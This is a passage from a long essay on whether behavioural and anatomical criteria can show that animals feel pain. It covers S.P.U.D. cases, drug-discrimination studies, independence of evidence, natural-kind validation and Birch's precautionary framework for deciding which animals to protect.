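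They saw the failure to build domain-general learners as a major obstacle, but AI systems have become much more general since then. If a system with no such body and no stake in its own survival learned in all five ways, that would be evidence against their account of robots, but not against the claim about evolution.

### Acting for a goal

Mason and Lavery start from abilities that S.P.U.D. subjects seem to lack, rather than from a theory of consciousness. They propose testing in people whether those abilities require feeling. One candidate is goal-directed action, which Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, see as a consequence of unlimited associative learning.

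The usual test of whether an animal acts out of habit or for an outcome is to make a reward lose its value. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, and the experimenter then lets it eat as much of that food as it wants. The rat is then returned to the lever, which no longer delivers food. A rat that presses out of habit will carry on as before, while one that presses to get the food will press less straight away, although nothing has happened at the lever to discourage it. To do this, the second rat must know what pressing leads to and take into account how much it wants that outcome now.

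A version of the test for pain might use an injured octopus that had learned to pull a lever for a local anaesthetic. If the experimenter numbed the wound first and the octopus immediately pulled less, it would seem to want the drug for its effect on the wound. This would be better evidence than more pulling after an injury, which might only mean that the injury had made the animal more active. But a signal from the wound could also determine how much the octopus valued the drug without the octopus feeling it, so the result would not settle whether the octopus felt relief.

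Human experiments could help here, because researchers can show people a reward without their noticing it. In one experiment that Mason and Lavery cite, hidden pictures of pizza or pie selectively affected how people responded after they had eaten their fill. So people can apparently take a reward's current value into account without noticing the picture of it. But the participants were following instructions, and nobody knows whether the same would happen with an action they had learned from hidden rewards alone.

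Mason and Lavery also suggest testing whether someone working for a hidden reward would clear an obstacle, or use their mouth if they couldn't use a hand. Pflüger's decapitated frogs are a reason for caution, because they wiped off acid with the other foot after losing the nearer one. But wiping is inborn, while the proposed test involves an action the person has just learned.

Second-order conditioning suggests another experiment. Decerebrate rats and severed spinal cords can learn that one event predicts another, and can learn to avoid a shock. Mason and Lavery ask whether these systems could combine the two abilities. A test would repeatedly pair a harmless touch with a shock, then check whether the animal learned a response that prevented only the touch. Ginsburg and Jablonka's view implies that it would fail. If it succeeded, a system that most researchers assume feels nothing could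 build new learning on earlier learning.

If flexible and open-ended learning requires feeling, some fish are good candidates for having it. Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for a chance to display to a rival, and goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food. A barramundi swam 10 feet to touch a target that had previously been paired with food. Goldfish have also learned to jump over a hurdle to change a pair of lights from a pattern that predicted a shock to one that did not. This last experiment is the most relevant to pain because the fish were working to change a *signal* of harm.

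### Memory, mirrors and discomfort

Working memory tasks are promising tests of conscious sight because people with blindsight fail when they have to wait before responding. Andreas Nieder and colleagues gave crows a visual task with a delay, after which the crows had to choose among several responses, so they couldn't simply prepare a movement when the stimulus appeared. Mason and Lavery find it very plausible that this task detects conscious sight, and suggest giving it to people while asking them what they see. Even then, the task would show only that crows consciously see, since a crow could remember a flash of light for several seconds without minding it.

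Mason and Lavery add discomfort to the mirror test to make it a test of feeling as well as perception. Experimenters would mark a fish's head, where it could see the mark only in a mirror, with either a black triangle that came with discomfort or a white circle that didn't. After several trials, they would put a harmless triangle or circle on the fish's tail, which it can see directly. If the fish reacted more strongly to the triangle, but not when the triangle was on the side of the tank, it would seem to have connected the discomfort with a mark on its own body. That would be more relevant to pain than ordinary self-recognition, but the fish might have learned the connection from nociception it never felt.

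A similar proposal builds on a memory experiment in which rats smelled four odours in different places and later had to pick which of two had come first. In the new version, an animal would smell the odours while in different states, such as hungry or full, and then have to choose the one it had smelled in the worse state. To pass, it would have to remember its state as well as the odour, but a stored record of hunger need not be a memory of *feeling* hungry.

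### Rats that report a drug

Researchers who study psychoactive drugs have trained rats to indicate their internal state. On days when a rat receives a drug, only one of two levers provides food, and on days without the drug, only the other lever does. The rat learns to choose a lever according to whether it has had the drug. The experimenter can then put it in a new state and see which lever it presses.

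Mason and Lavery describe some striking results:

- Rats trained to recognise PTZ, a drug that causes anxiety in people, no longer did so if they also received an anti-anxiety drug. When they met a cat, they pressed the PTZ lever although they had not had any PTZ.
- Rats trained to recognise an alcohol hangover pressed the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal, and also after an eight-hour shift in their day, similar to jet lag.
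- Rats with arthritis were better at recognising aspirin than healthy rats.

A rat that had learned only to detect PTZ in its body should not have pressed the PTZ lever in response to a cat. It must have been reacting to something the drug and the cat had in common, and fear is an obvious candidate. The aspirin result is the most relevant to pain, because aspirin would be easier to notice if it relieved an ache.

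The rats seem to classify states that people find unpleasant, which comes closer to feeling than remembering a flash of light does. But both the drug and the cat could cause a pounding heart or tense muscles, and a rat might recognise these without finding them unpleasant. And aspirin reduces nociceptive signals from an arthritic joint whether or not the rat feels them. One could test whether the rat is recognising a pounding heart by giving it a drug that raises its heart rate without making it anxious. If it didn't press the PTZ lever, that explanation would be less likely.

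Decerebrate pigeons can use a coloured light to decide when to peck, and people can apparently respond to cues they do not notice, so choosing the right lever doesn't by itself require awareness. Because these subjects usually do little better than chance, Mason and Lavery suggest requiring animals to be right more than 90% of the time, and adding a delay and a choice of responses, as in the crow experiment. A higher pass mark would help exclude the kind of guessing seen in blindsight, but not an accurate detector that feels nothing, such as a robot with a good battery gauge, which could press the "low battery" lever correctly every time.

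Mason and Lavery think that similar results from fish could be highly persuasive. A fish trained to press a lever when given an anxiety-causing drug might also press it when it saw a predator, or after an injury, unless it had first received a painkiller. Such a result would show much more than withdrawal from a harmful stimulus does, because pressing a lever is not a natural response to any of these states.

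## Whether a cluster of markers is better evidence than one

Each test of pain so far could be passed without feeling pain, but researchers who use pain criteria can reply that they never meant to rely on a single marker. An unfeeling system might meet any one criterion by accident. If an animal meets many different criteria, a sceptic has to explain each one without appealing to experience, while experience could explain them all.

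A cluster of markers is better evidence than one if the markers are separate pieces of evidence. Five friends who say a restaurant has closed are convincing if each walked past it, but much less so if they all read the same post online.

### What five passes are worth

In an invented example, 90% of sentient systems and 60% of non-sentient ones pass a certain test. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, so a pass is weak evidence. Suppose an animal passes five tests like this, and someone had initially given it a 10% chance of being sentient, or odds of 1 to 9. If the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5:

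odds after five passes = (1 ÷ 9) × 1.5⁵ ≈ 0.84

That is a probability of about 46%, so five weak results together have made an unlikely hypothesis almost as likely as not. They can do this because about 59 out of 100 sentient systems would pass all five (0.9⁵), compared with about 8 out of 100 non-sentient ones (0.6⁵).

Now suppose that a single mechanism is enough to pass all five tests, and that 90% of sentient systems and 60% of non-sentient ones have it. Any system that passes the first test will also pass the other four, so those four add no evidence. The ratio stays at 1.5, and the probability of sentience rises from 10% to only about 14%.

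### How the eight criteria depend on each other

Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, checked the eight criteria of Birch, Burn and colleagues for this kind of double counting and found a lot of it:

- An animal can't have nerve pathways from its nociceptors to integrative brain regions (the third criterion) without having the nociceptors and the regions (the first and second).
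- Animals that have a system for nociception always seem to have one for damping it too. Drugs that resemble its chemicals may then change the animal's responses, so a weak version of the fourth criterion comes almost free with the first.
- A convincing trade-off (the fifth) is indirect evidence that signals about harm reach a place where the animal combines them with other information, which is the third criterion again.
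- Learning to take a painkiller, or to go where one is available, is a case of learning (the seventh). Giving something up for a painkiller is close to a trade-off (the fifth).

Irvine recommends that researchers start with trade-offs, then look for independent evidence from stricter versions of flexible self-protection and learning. On this analysis, passing all eight criteria might provide only about three independent findings. If each independent pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eight would raise a 10% prior to 74%, but three would raise it to 27%.

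Irvine also gives low priority to the eighth criterion, valuing a painkiller when injured, while Birch, Burn and colleagues find it compelling by itself. The criterion overlaps only partly with learning. If injured octopuses come to prefer a chamber where they received an anaesthetic and uninjured ones do not, the ability to learn about places doesn't explain the difference. The result therefore adds evidence even for someone who already knew that octopuses learn well.

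Dung points to a different kind of dependence among the criteria. The second, third and fifth all rest on the idea that combining information is a sign of experience, so a system that can meet one of them without experience might well meet the other two without it. The forum post *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project* makes a related criticism of a model for comparing animals, which treated each behavioural sign as independent.

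The markers could also occur together because of how an animal lives. Animals that move around, get hurt and live long enough to recover would benefit from guarding their wounds, remembering where they were injured and weighing danger against food. They might evolve all three abilities whether or not they felt anything.

### Systems that someone chose or built to pass

The ratio also depends on which results get reported. Suppose researchers give an animal five independent tests, with the same invented pass rates, and report only that it passed at least one. About 99% of non-sentient systems would pass at least one, as would practically all sentient ones, so the report is almost no evidence of sentience. Reviewers can reduce this problem by counting failures as well as passes, but only if researchers publish the failures.

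Designing a system to pass the tests weakens the evidence more drastically. If an engineer keeps adjusting a robot until it guards its arm, it will guard its arm whether or not it feels anything, so the guarding has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. More tests don't help if the engineer adjusts the robot to pass those too. The gaming problem with language models is similar.

Dung doesn't regard a machine designed to pass a test as strong evidence against the test, because with enough ingenuity engineers could get a machine through almost any test of consciousness. He also thinks tests of animals can meet a lower standard than tests of machines, since animals share ancestors with humans, which makes it more likely that similar behaviour has a similar cause. That seems right for a rat, but it is less helpful for an octopus, which is only very distantly related to humans.

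### How the supposedly unfeeling systems score

We can test the clustering reply by looking for a system that has the whole cluster but that most researchers assume feels nothing. The table combines results from different experiments and uses the original wording of the criteria. "Not met" means there is a positive reason to think the system lacks the feature, and "untested" means none of the experiments covered so far settles whether it has the feature. The decerebrate mammal in the table still has its midbrain.

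| Criterion | Isolated spinal cord | Decerebrate mammal | Unaware human | Nematode | Plant | Purpose-built robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Partly met |
| 2. Brain regions that combine the senses | Not met | Met | Met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| 3. Pathways from nociceptors to those regions | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
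| 4. Painkillers change responses to harm | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met | Untested |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Partly met | Met | Untested | Not met | Untested | Partly met |
| 7. Learning about harm | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Met | Untested | Met |
| 8. Valuing a painkiller when injured | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Untested | Untested | Untested |

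Some of these entries are judgement calls. The spinal cord partly meets the sixth criterion because decapitated frogs wiped acid off their skin. The unaware human partly meets the eighth because former heroin users worked for morphine they apparently couldn't feel, though they weren't injured. The pea experiments don't count towards the seventh because they used light rather than anything harmful. The robot partly meets the anatomical criteria because its electronics do a similar job to nerves.

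The nematode's entry for the second criterion is the most disputed. Andrews says the worm has a place where it combines information from its senses, while Irvine says it fails this criterion. The insect biologist Meghan Barrett argues that the failure reflects more than a gap in the research, since biologists have mapped all the connections in the worm's nervous system. But the map doesn't show how much combining is enough, and Andrews and Irvine seem to disagree about that. The sixth entry is easier to judge. According to Brown and Birch, the worm responds to what it senses with little more than moving forward, slowing down, reversing and turning, so it has no obvious way to tend a wound.

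No system in the table clearly meets more than four criteria, while laboratory rats meet all eight. This gives the clustering reply some support. It may be much easier for an unfeeling system to pass one test than to pass them all.

However, the decerebrate mammal and the unaware human have the best scores, and they are also the systems most like an ordinary mammal. The table fits two explanations. One is that the criteria track experience, since some researchers think a decerebrate mammal may feel, and a sleeping person can certainly feel when awake. (That person meets the three anatomical criteria awake or asleep, so those criteria could show at most a capacity for experience.) The other explanation is that the criteria track resemblance to mammals, which scientists had in mind when they drew up the earlier lists.

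It also has gaps, with 11 of the 48 entries untested, including five for the eighth criterion, valuing a painkiller. That marker may look like the hardest to fake partly because few people have tried to get a supposedly unfeeling system to show it.

### Looking for a natural kind

To interpret a cluster, researchers need to know why its markers occur together. In *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, Shea and Bayne (2010) propose a method for finding out. They developed it for patients in a vegetative state, who show no outward sign of awareness.

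In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a car accident. An area involved in imagining movement became active when they told her to imagine playing tennis, and areas involved in navigation became active when they told her to imagine walking through her home. The activity lasted the full 30 seconds until they told her to relax, and looked the same as in 34 healthy volunteers.

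Shea and Bayne consider this fairly strong evidence that she was conscious, because she seemed to be doing something deliberately. But a conscious patient who could not do anything deliberately would fail the test. To find such patients, doctors need tests that go beyond the everyday signs of consciousness, such as speech and voluntary action.

Medicine has solved this sort of problem before. Doctors once recognised a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. They diagnosed it from liver inflammation and the patient's history, after ruling out other causes, and no test was conclusive. But the signs occurred together more often than they would by chance, so researchers looked for a common cause, and in 1989 they identified the hepatitis C virus. Doctors can now test for the virus and correct diagnoses based on the older signs.

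Hepatitis C is a *natural kind*, a category whose members resemble each other for some underlying reason. Dirt isn't one, because there is nothing more to being dirt than seeming like dirt. If consciousness is a natural kind, tests for it should form what Shea and Bayne call a "nomological cluster". This means that:

1. people or animals pass the tests together more often than chance would predict, given what else is known; and
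2. results on some of the tests help to predict results on the others.

The researchers would begin by looking for everyday signs and running promising laboratory tests in people who are awake, asleep, anaesthetised or brain-damaged. They would give less weight to tests that didn't fit with the rest, look for whatever explained the remaining cluster, and use that explanation to design better tests. They could eventually trust a new test over one they had started with.

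People's brains respond more strongly to their own name when they are counting how often they hear it than when they are just listening. One study found this difference in 14 patients who showed some signs of awareness, but not in 8 vegetative patients. If the test's results matched those of other tests of consciousness, the missing difference would be evidence that those 8 patients were not conscious at the time.

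Markers can also cluster because of something other than consciousness. Someone who falls asleep might fail several tests at once, but sleep changes many things besides consciousness. Shea and Bayne therefore want researchers to separate the effects of consciousness from those of being awake.

Brown and Birch take a similar approach to animals. They regard any list of markers as provisional, so they refined the trade-off marker instead of dropping it. They concede that nobody knows whether species that make trade-offs also tend to pass tests such as trace conditioning or reversal learning. Until someone finds out, it isn't clear that the pain markers form a cluster in Shea and Bayne's sense.

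This method looks for markers that go together, while the earlier arithmetic gives such markers less weight. The two are compatible only if sentience links the markers. If 100 sentient and 100 non-sentient systems take two independent tests with the same pass rates as before, 78% of those that pass the first test will pass the second, compared with 66% of those that fail the first. The results go together because sentient systems tend to do better on both tests. Among the non-sentient systems alone, passing one test makes no difference to the chance of passing the other.

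If the results were still correlated among non-sentient systems, something other than sentience would have to explain the correlation, such as a general ability to learn. But to check this, researchers would need to know which systems were non-sentient.

### Abilities that fail together

Birch's approach avoids part of this problem by comparing an animal with itself. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020), he proposes that consciously perceiving a stimulus improves a cluster of abilities related to it, compared with perceiving it unconsciously. He calls this the *facilitation hypothesis*. It isn't a theory of what consciousness is, and Birch thinks it is compatible with all the main theories.

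Browning and Birch give three examples of abilities that may belong to the cluster: trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and learning from the consequences of an action. They don't think any one of these alone would be strong evidence of consciousness, since another species might manage it without being conscious. They are more interested in whether a distinctive kind of processing supports all of them.

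In a hypothetical experiment, researchers flash a pattern to a bee, sometimes followed by a second image that masks it. Without the mask, the bee can use the pattern in all three kinds of task. With the mask, it fails all three, but can still learn that the pattern predicts sugar if the two overlap in time. The bee apparently registers the pattern in both cases, but the mask removes all three abilities together. If people lost the same abilities when they stopped being aware of a pattern, it would be reasonable to suspect that the bee had stopped being aware of it too.

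An experiment that Dung describes partly answers the objection that the mask merely weakens the signal and that harder tasks need a stronger one. In 2021 Ben-Haim and colleagues had people and rhesus monkeys look for a target on one of two sides of a screen. A cue always appeared first on the opposite side. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, both species learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, people reported not seeing it, and both species were slower than with a cue that predicted nothing. If the brief cue were just a weaker version of the long one, we would expect it to help less, not to slow the search.

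Dung considers this the best kind of behavioural evidence, but notes that a brief cue may attract the eyes and still be too weak for an animal to learn what it predicts. The researchers addressed this in people by telling them about the hidden cues. The participants then noticed more cues and did better, although the cues lasted no longer than before. Monkeys can't be told about the cues, so Dung suggests showing the cue for the same length of time with and without a mask. Another option is to show each eye a different image, which makes people see the two images alternately even though neither changes. Researchers have already adapted this method for monkeys, and there is evidence that masking works in rats.

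All of this concerns conscious sight. Browning and Birch point out that there is no equivalent of masking for feelings, so until someone finds one, the facilitation hypothesis could provide good evidence that bees consciously see, but not that they suffer.

### Dung's assessment of the criteria

Dung brings several of these ideas together in a list of eight features that make a test of animal consciousness more convincing. The first three make the comparison with humans closer:

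- The behaviour resembles what people do and isn't a simple reflex.
- Experiments suggest that people can do it only when they are conscious of the stimulus.
- Animals show two contrasting patterns of response that match those of people with and without awareness, as the monkeys did.

Three more come from theories of consciousness:

- The test requires selective attention. Archerfish, for instance, respond faster to a target if a cue has shown where it will appear, but more slowly if the delay is too long, as mammals do.
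- It requires combining information from many sources.
- It requires an animal to keep track of its own mental states, such as how sure it is.

The last two improve a test that already has some of the other features:

- It uses masking or a similar method to vary awareness while changing the stimulus as little as possible.
- Its results correlate with those of other tests, across species or across conditions.

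The eight pain criteria do badly by this standard. Dung thinks nociceptors and responses to painkillers are evidence about an animal's nociceptive system but not about whether it experiences the harm. Integrative brain regions, the pathways to them and trade-offs all depend on the value of combining information. Flexible self-protection, learning and valuing a painkiller have only the first feature on his list. He concludes that the criteria are "rather weak evidence" for scientific purposes, although he accepts them for deciding which animals the law should protect.

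Dung explains how researchers could improve one of these markers, the way animals trade off avoiding harm against other needs. In a 2008 experiment, goldfish tried to feed less often in a part of the tank where they received shocks, especially strong ones, but tried more often the longer they had gone without food. He thinks such trade-offs would become an important test if researchers defined them so that they draw on many cognitive systems, people need consciousness to make them, and nematodes can't make them. There is no direct evidence on whether people need consciousness to make such trade-offs.

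Part of Dung's standard seems too strict. He gives no weight to the comparison with humans if people *ever* produce the behaviour unconsciously. But if people could only rarely do it without awareness, seeing an animal do it could still raise the probability that the animal was aware.

Dung also says that failing his tests is much weaker evidence against consciousness than passing them is for it. *Can a marker approach exclude?* describes a stronger position, the "asymmetry view", on which a lack of markers provides no evidence. Whether either is right depends on how hard the test is. In the earlier example, 10% of sentient systems and 40% of non-sentient ones fail, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers a 10% prior to less than 3%, which makes it stronger evidence than a pass. If only 15% of sentient systems and 10% of non-sentient ones passed a much harder test, a pass would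 still have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but a failure would lower the prior only from 10% to about 9.5%. Dung's tests mostly require sophisticated abilities, so his claim is reasonable for them. It would be harder to defend for a test for nociceptors, which he considers plausibly necessary for pain.

### Validating a cluster without known cases

The percentages in these examples are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could replace them with real ones. To measure how often sentient and non-sentient animals pass a test, researchers would need a varied group of animals known to be sentient and another group known to be non-sentient. If they had such groups, they would have much less need for the test.

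Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, call the general difficulty the "validation challenge" and reject three common responses to it. Some scientists redefine consciousness as something easier to measure, which may just change the subject. Others accept a new test if it agrees with everyday signs such as verbal report, but a test accepted on that basis could never correct those signs, and many of them don't apply to babies or animals. Others derive their tests from a theory of consciousness, but those tests are as controversial as the theory.

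Bayne and Shea think the natural-kind strategy does better because it doesn't require starting with a set of certain cases. Doctors had no certain way to identify hepatitis C before researchers found the virus. The signs only had to be good enough to lead researchers to a common cause. Once they knew the cause, they could tell where diagnoses based on the signs had been wrong.

The comparison works best for people. Doctors studying hepatitis could assume that human livers work in much the same way, and Shea and Bayne make a similar assumption about vegetative patients' brains. They admit that the method becomes extremely hard to apply to octopuses or robots, in which consciousness might have a different physical basis.

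Bayne and Shea answer that scientists can often separate what is essential to a kind from what merely accompanies it. For example, nitrogen is a gas in everyday conditions, but once scientists understood what produces its properties, they could see that it can also be a liquid at other temperatures and pressures. Similarly, if researchers found that some way of processing information explained the cluster in humans, they could look for it in an octopus without expecting to find a human-like brain. But if the explanation involved structures that only mammals have, they might still have little idea what to say about octopuses.

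The philosopher Ian Phillips also objects that researchers disagree about which signs of consciousness to start from, and that their choice could affect which clusters they find. Bayne and Shea reply that there is plenty of agreement, and that groups with different starting points might converge on the same kind. But they concede that the groups might find different kinds, just as one group of doctors could have found hepatitis A and another hepatitis B.

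Markers of pain such as learning, trade-offs and self-protection could cluster because they all depend on flexible control of behaviour, which might exist without feeling. In people, reports of pain can help show which cluster involves feeling. An octopus can't report pain, so researchers would have to show that its cluster has the same cause as the human one.

They could at least test whether the whole cluster occurs in a system that most of them assume feels nothing. A decerebrate mammal is a good candidate because the table shows that it fails none of the criteria, and only trade-offs and valuing a painkiller when injured remain untested.

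## Using fallible criteria to decide which animals to protect

Systems that probably feel nothing can meet several of the eight pain criteria, so an animal's score can't prove that it feels pain. But a government deciding whether cooks may boil crabs alive only needs to know whether pain is likely enough to justify the trouble of preventing it.

### The costs of the two errors

Lawmakers can err by protecting animals that feel nothing, which restricts people and raises costs for no benefit, or by failing to protect animals that can suffer, which may allow a great deal of suffering. Yeates argues in *Ascribing Sentience* (2022) that the second mistake is likely to be far worse, other things being equal.

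*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) opens with a human example of the second mistake. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she was able to correct them, which a crab could never do. She reported that she had been frightened and in pain, and had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

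A simple model shows how the costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability that an animal can suffer, C the cost of protecting it needlessly, and S the cost of wrongly leaving it unprotected. Protecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not protecting it has an expected cost of p × S. Protection is therefore worthwhile if

p > C ÷ (C + S).

If failing to protect an animal that can suffer is nine times as bad as protecting one that can't, a government should protect any animal with more than a 10% chance of being able to suffer. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should protect only animals with more than a 50% chance. The same evidence could therefore justify stunning crabs before boiling them but not closing down crab fishing, which would do much more harm if crabs can't suffer.

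Nobody knows how to compare a crab's suffering with a fisherman's income, so the model can't produce a real threshold, but it implies that the threshold should vary between decisions. In a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki asks for a more domain-sensitive justification for giving priority to avoiding the second mistake. For example, pain relief for an unresponsive patient costs little, while new rules for an entire food industry may cost a lot.

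Scientific conventions usually guard more against false positives than against missed effects. Yeates explains that experimenters commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there, but a 20% chance of missing one that is. This is a sensible way to keep false findings out of journals. A government that waits for a statistically significant result before protecting an animal adopts the same balance, and leaves unstudied animals unprotected.

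British law shows that evidence alone doesn't determine which animals get protection. Rules on animal research covered some cephalopods from 1993, but the Animal Welfare Act 2006 left them out. The evidence had not weakened by then, so Yeates concludes that lawmakers used it differently in the two cases.

### What five out of eight means

Birch, Burn and colleagues recommend that welfare law treat an animal group as sentient if it clearly meets five of the eight criteria, their threshold for "strong evidence". Every criterion counts equally.

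The phrase "strong evidence" is easy to misread. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, point out that no defender of the framework has claimed that five criteria guarantee sentience, or even make it more likely than not. The evidence is meant to be strong enough to justify precautions. (One of the paper's authors, Alexandra Schnell, also worked on the 2021 report.)

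This is also how Fischer and colleagues reply to Mason and Lavery. They accept that unconscious people meet four of the criteria and that decerebrate rats protect their injuries. They think these cases show that the criteria can't settle whether an animal is sentient, which the framework was never meant to do. If the law required evidence that no S.P.U.D. subject could produce, many animals might suffer while researchers looked for it.

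The reply shows that a criterion can be useful for policy despite a single false positive. But S.P.U.D. cases still matter for precaution, because a score justifies action only if it raises the probability of sentience. Someone who initially gives an animal a 1% chance of being sentient, and would support protecting it at 10%, needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11. Whether meeting five criteria provides that much evidence depends on how often non-sentient animals would meet them and how much the criteria overlap.

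### The comparison with birds in 1970

The framework could have used four criteria or six, and Fischer and colleagues say there has been little defence of using five. They defend it with a case from 1970, when the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act from a handful of species to warm-blooded animals in general, including birds. They worked out how birds would have scored on the evidence available in 1969, most of which came from pigeons.

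By then researchers had given birds painkillers, trained them to avoid harm and identified regions of their brains that combine information. The evidence on nociceptors was mixed. Nobody had tested whether birds make trade-offs, protect themselves flexibly or value painkillers when injured. Birds would have met three criteria with high confidence, and the evidence for another two was weaker.

Flies and cockroaches now meet six criteria. Both meet the four about the nervous system and the one about learning. Flies also make trade-offs, and cockroaches protect themselves flexibly. Fischer and colleagues argue that if lawmakers were right to protect birds on the basis of three criteria, a threshold of five is hard to object to.

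Fischer and colleagues argue that in 1970 it was much less obvious that birds were more likely to be sentient than flies. Behaviourism still had a strong influence on psychology, and many people believed that consciousness required a neocortex or language. This is their reply to the objection that birds needed less evidence than flies because they were always more likely to be sentient.

That shows people doubted that birds were sentient, but not that they doubted it as much as they did for flies. Strict behaviourists avoided talking about feelings in dogs too, and the law protected dogs anyway. The difference matters because someone who began by giving birds a 50% chance of being sentient and flies a 2% chance would need evidence 49 times as strong for flies to reach the same estimate for both, and three extra criteria might not be enough.

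It is also unclear whether the 1970 decision reflects any standard of evidence. Sentience researchers had no input into the original Act of 1966. People who approve of the decision today may do so because they are now confident that birds are sentient, but that doesn't show the decision was justified by the evidence available in 1970.

The costs also differed. Fischer and colleagues mention that the law left out birds used in research and agriculture, where protection would have been most expensive. The US Department of Agriculture did not issue welfare standards for other birds until 2023. The precedent is therefore a good answer to the objection that six criteria are too few to justify any precaution for flies, but it provides little support for expensive rules on insect farms. Fischer and colleagues conclude only that many insects deserve some moral consideration, even if the law doesn't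 enforce it.

### Refining the score

Fischer and colleagues suggest three changes that could reduce false positives without causing many more false negatives. The first is to weight the criteria. For example, valuing a painkiller might be worth two points and learning only one, and weak evidence might earn a quarter of the available points.

The table applies this idea to two imaginary animals, with invented weights that add up to eight. Animal A has robust evidence for five criteria. Animal B has robust evidence for four and weak evidence for two more.

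| Criterion | Points available | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brain regions that combine the senses | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pathways to those regions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Response to painkillers | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Trade-offs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flexible self-protection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learning about harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valuing a painkiller when injured | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
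| **Weighted score** | **8** | **4.5** | **5** |
| **Criteria met under the current framework** | **8** | **5** | **4** |

Under the current framework, A reaches the threshold and B doesn't. With the weights, the reverse is true. If every criterion were worth one point but weak evidence still earned a quarter of a point, A would score 5 and B 4.5, so the result depends on both the weights and the credit for weak evidence. Fischer and colleagues accept that the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Using numbers lets people who disagree try their own and see whether the disagreement affects what anyone should do.

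Giving partial credit also helps with a problem the philosopher Rachael Brown raised about an earlier proposal by Birch, which required statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience. Brown argued that several weak lines of evidence can also justify precaution if they all support the same conclusion.

The second change is to count evidence that an animal lacks a feature. At present, an animal scores zero on a criterion if experimenters have looked for the feature and not found it, but also if nobody has looked. Fischer and colleagues would count a failed search as evidence against sentience. This would make little difference to insects for now, because Fischer and colleagues know of only one relevant study, on whether insects in the order that includes bees and wasps value painkillers. Researchers would also have to check that a negative result wasn't due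 to a test that didn't suit the animal.

The third change is to use evolutionary relationships. The current framework usually pools the evidence for a whole order of insects, though most of it may come from a few species. Most studies of the order that includes bees and wasps used fairly large social species, but most of its species are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. If a bee can remember which feeder was hot, that is only weak evidence that one of these wasps could do the same.

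Evolutionary relationships can also fill gaps in the evidence. Nobody has looked for nociceptors in fleas, so fleas get a very low rating on the first criterion. But fleas are closely related to flies, and every insect that researchers have examined has at least some of the genes for detecting harmful stimuli, so it would be surprising if fleas had none. Inferring from relatives works less well for features that evolve and disappear easily. Social living, for example, arose three times in one subfamily of bees, and species may have lost it again as many as twelve times.

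Fischer and colleagues expect these changes to affect which precautions are justified, but not whether precautions are justified at all. They mention that Adamo reports taking precautions in her own laboratory, even though she thinks insects probably don't feel pain.

### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Birch doesn't expect scientists to settle which animals are sentient any time soon, so he proposes asking a question that they can answer with current evidence. A *sentience candidate* is a system that meets two conditions:

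1. The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy.
2. The evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

An *investigation priority* does not qualify as a candidate, but further research could plausibly make it one, and humans affect it in ways that might then call for precautions.

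Birch decides which possibilities are realistic by looking at the theories that have substantial evidence behind them. These range from theories on which feeling requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to theories on which the midbrain, or another structure that does a similar job, is enough. Birch thinks scientists who disagree about which theory is right could still agree that all of these are worth taking seriously. He excludes theories on which a spinal cord or a single cell can feel, because they don't have enough evidence to guide policy.

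By this standard, a decerebrate rat that keeps its midbrain seems to be a sentience candidate, because Birch includes any system with the midbrain mechanisms Merker describes. Even if the rat probably feels nothing, as Mason and Lavery assume, there could still be a realistic chance that it suffers. Experimenters should then at least consider how to avoid hurting it, so the guidelines that let them operate without anaesthetic look hard to defend.

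Birch places the more disputed organisms as follows.

| Organism | Category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adult insects | Sentience candidate | They have a brain structure, the central complex, that seems to do a similar job to the vertebrate midbrain. |
| Insect larvae | Investigation priority | Their central complex is still developing. |
| Spiders | Investigation priority | Some seem to plan routes to their prey, but there are few controlled tests of pain markers. |
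| Slugs and snails | Investigation priority | They learn from reward and punishment, but so far only in simple ways. |
| Nematodes | Investigation priority | Their trade-offs seem to involve only responses to immediate stimuli. |
| Plants and single cells | Neither | They have nothing like a midbrain and no test results comparable to those from octopuses. |

The entry for insects covers about a million known species, although most of the behavioural evidence comes from bees and fruit flies. Birch generalises from these to other insects because all adult insects have a central complex. He already treats all adult fish as candidates based on shared midbrain mechanisms and tests of a few species, and thinks it would be a double standard to treat insects differently. But he calls this a judgement call, and says other experts could reasonably class most insects as investigation priorities.

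Slugs and snails show why Birch wants more than simple learning as evidence of feeling. Sea slugs bite more often when rewarded for it, but he reports that Brembs and colleagues found the same kind of learning in single neurons taken from the ganglia near the slug's mouth. Unless single neurons can feel, counting this learning as evidence gives another false positive.

Birch is more skeptical about nematodes than Andrews is, and doubts that they meet any criterion except the one about nociceptors. But he says he would accept them as candidates for sentience if they met many of the criteria, and that he doesn't consider it absurd to regard any animal as sentient.

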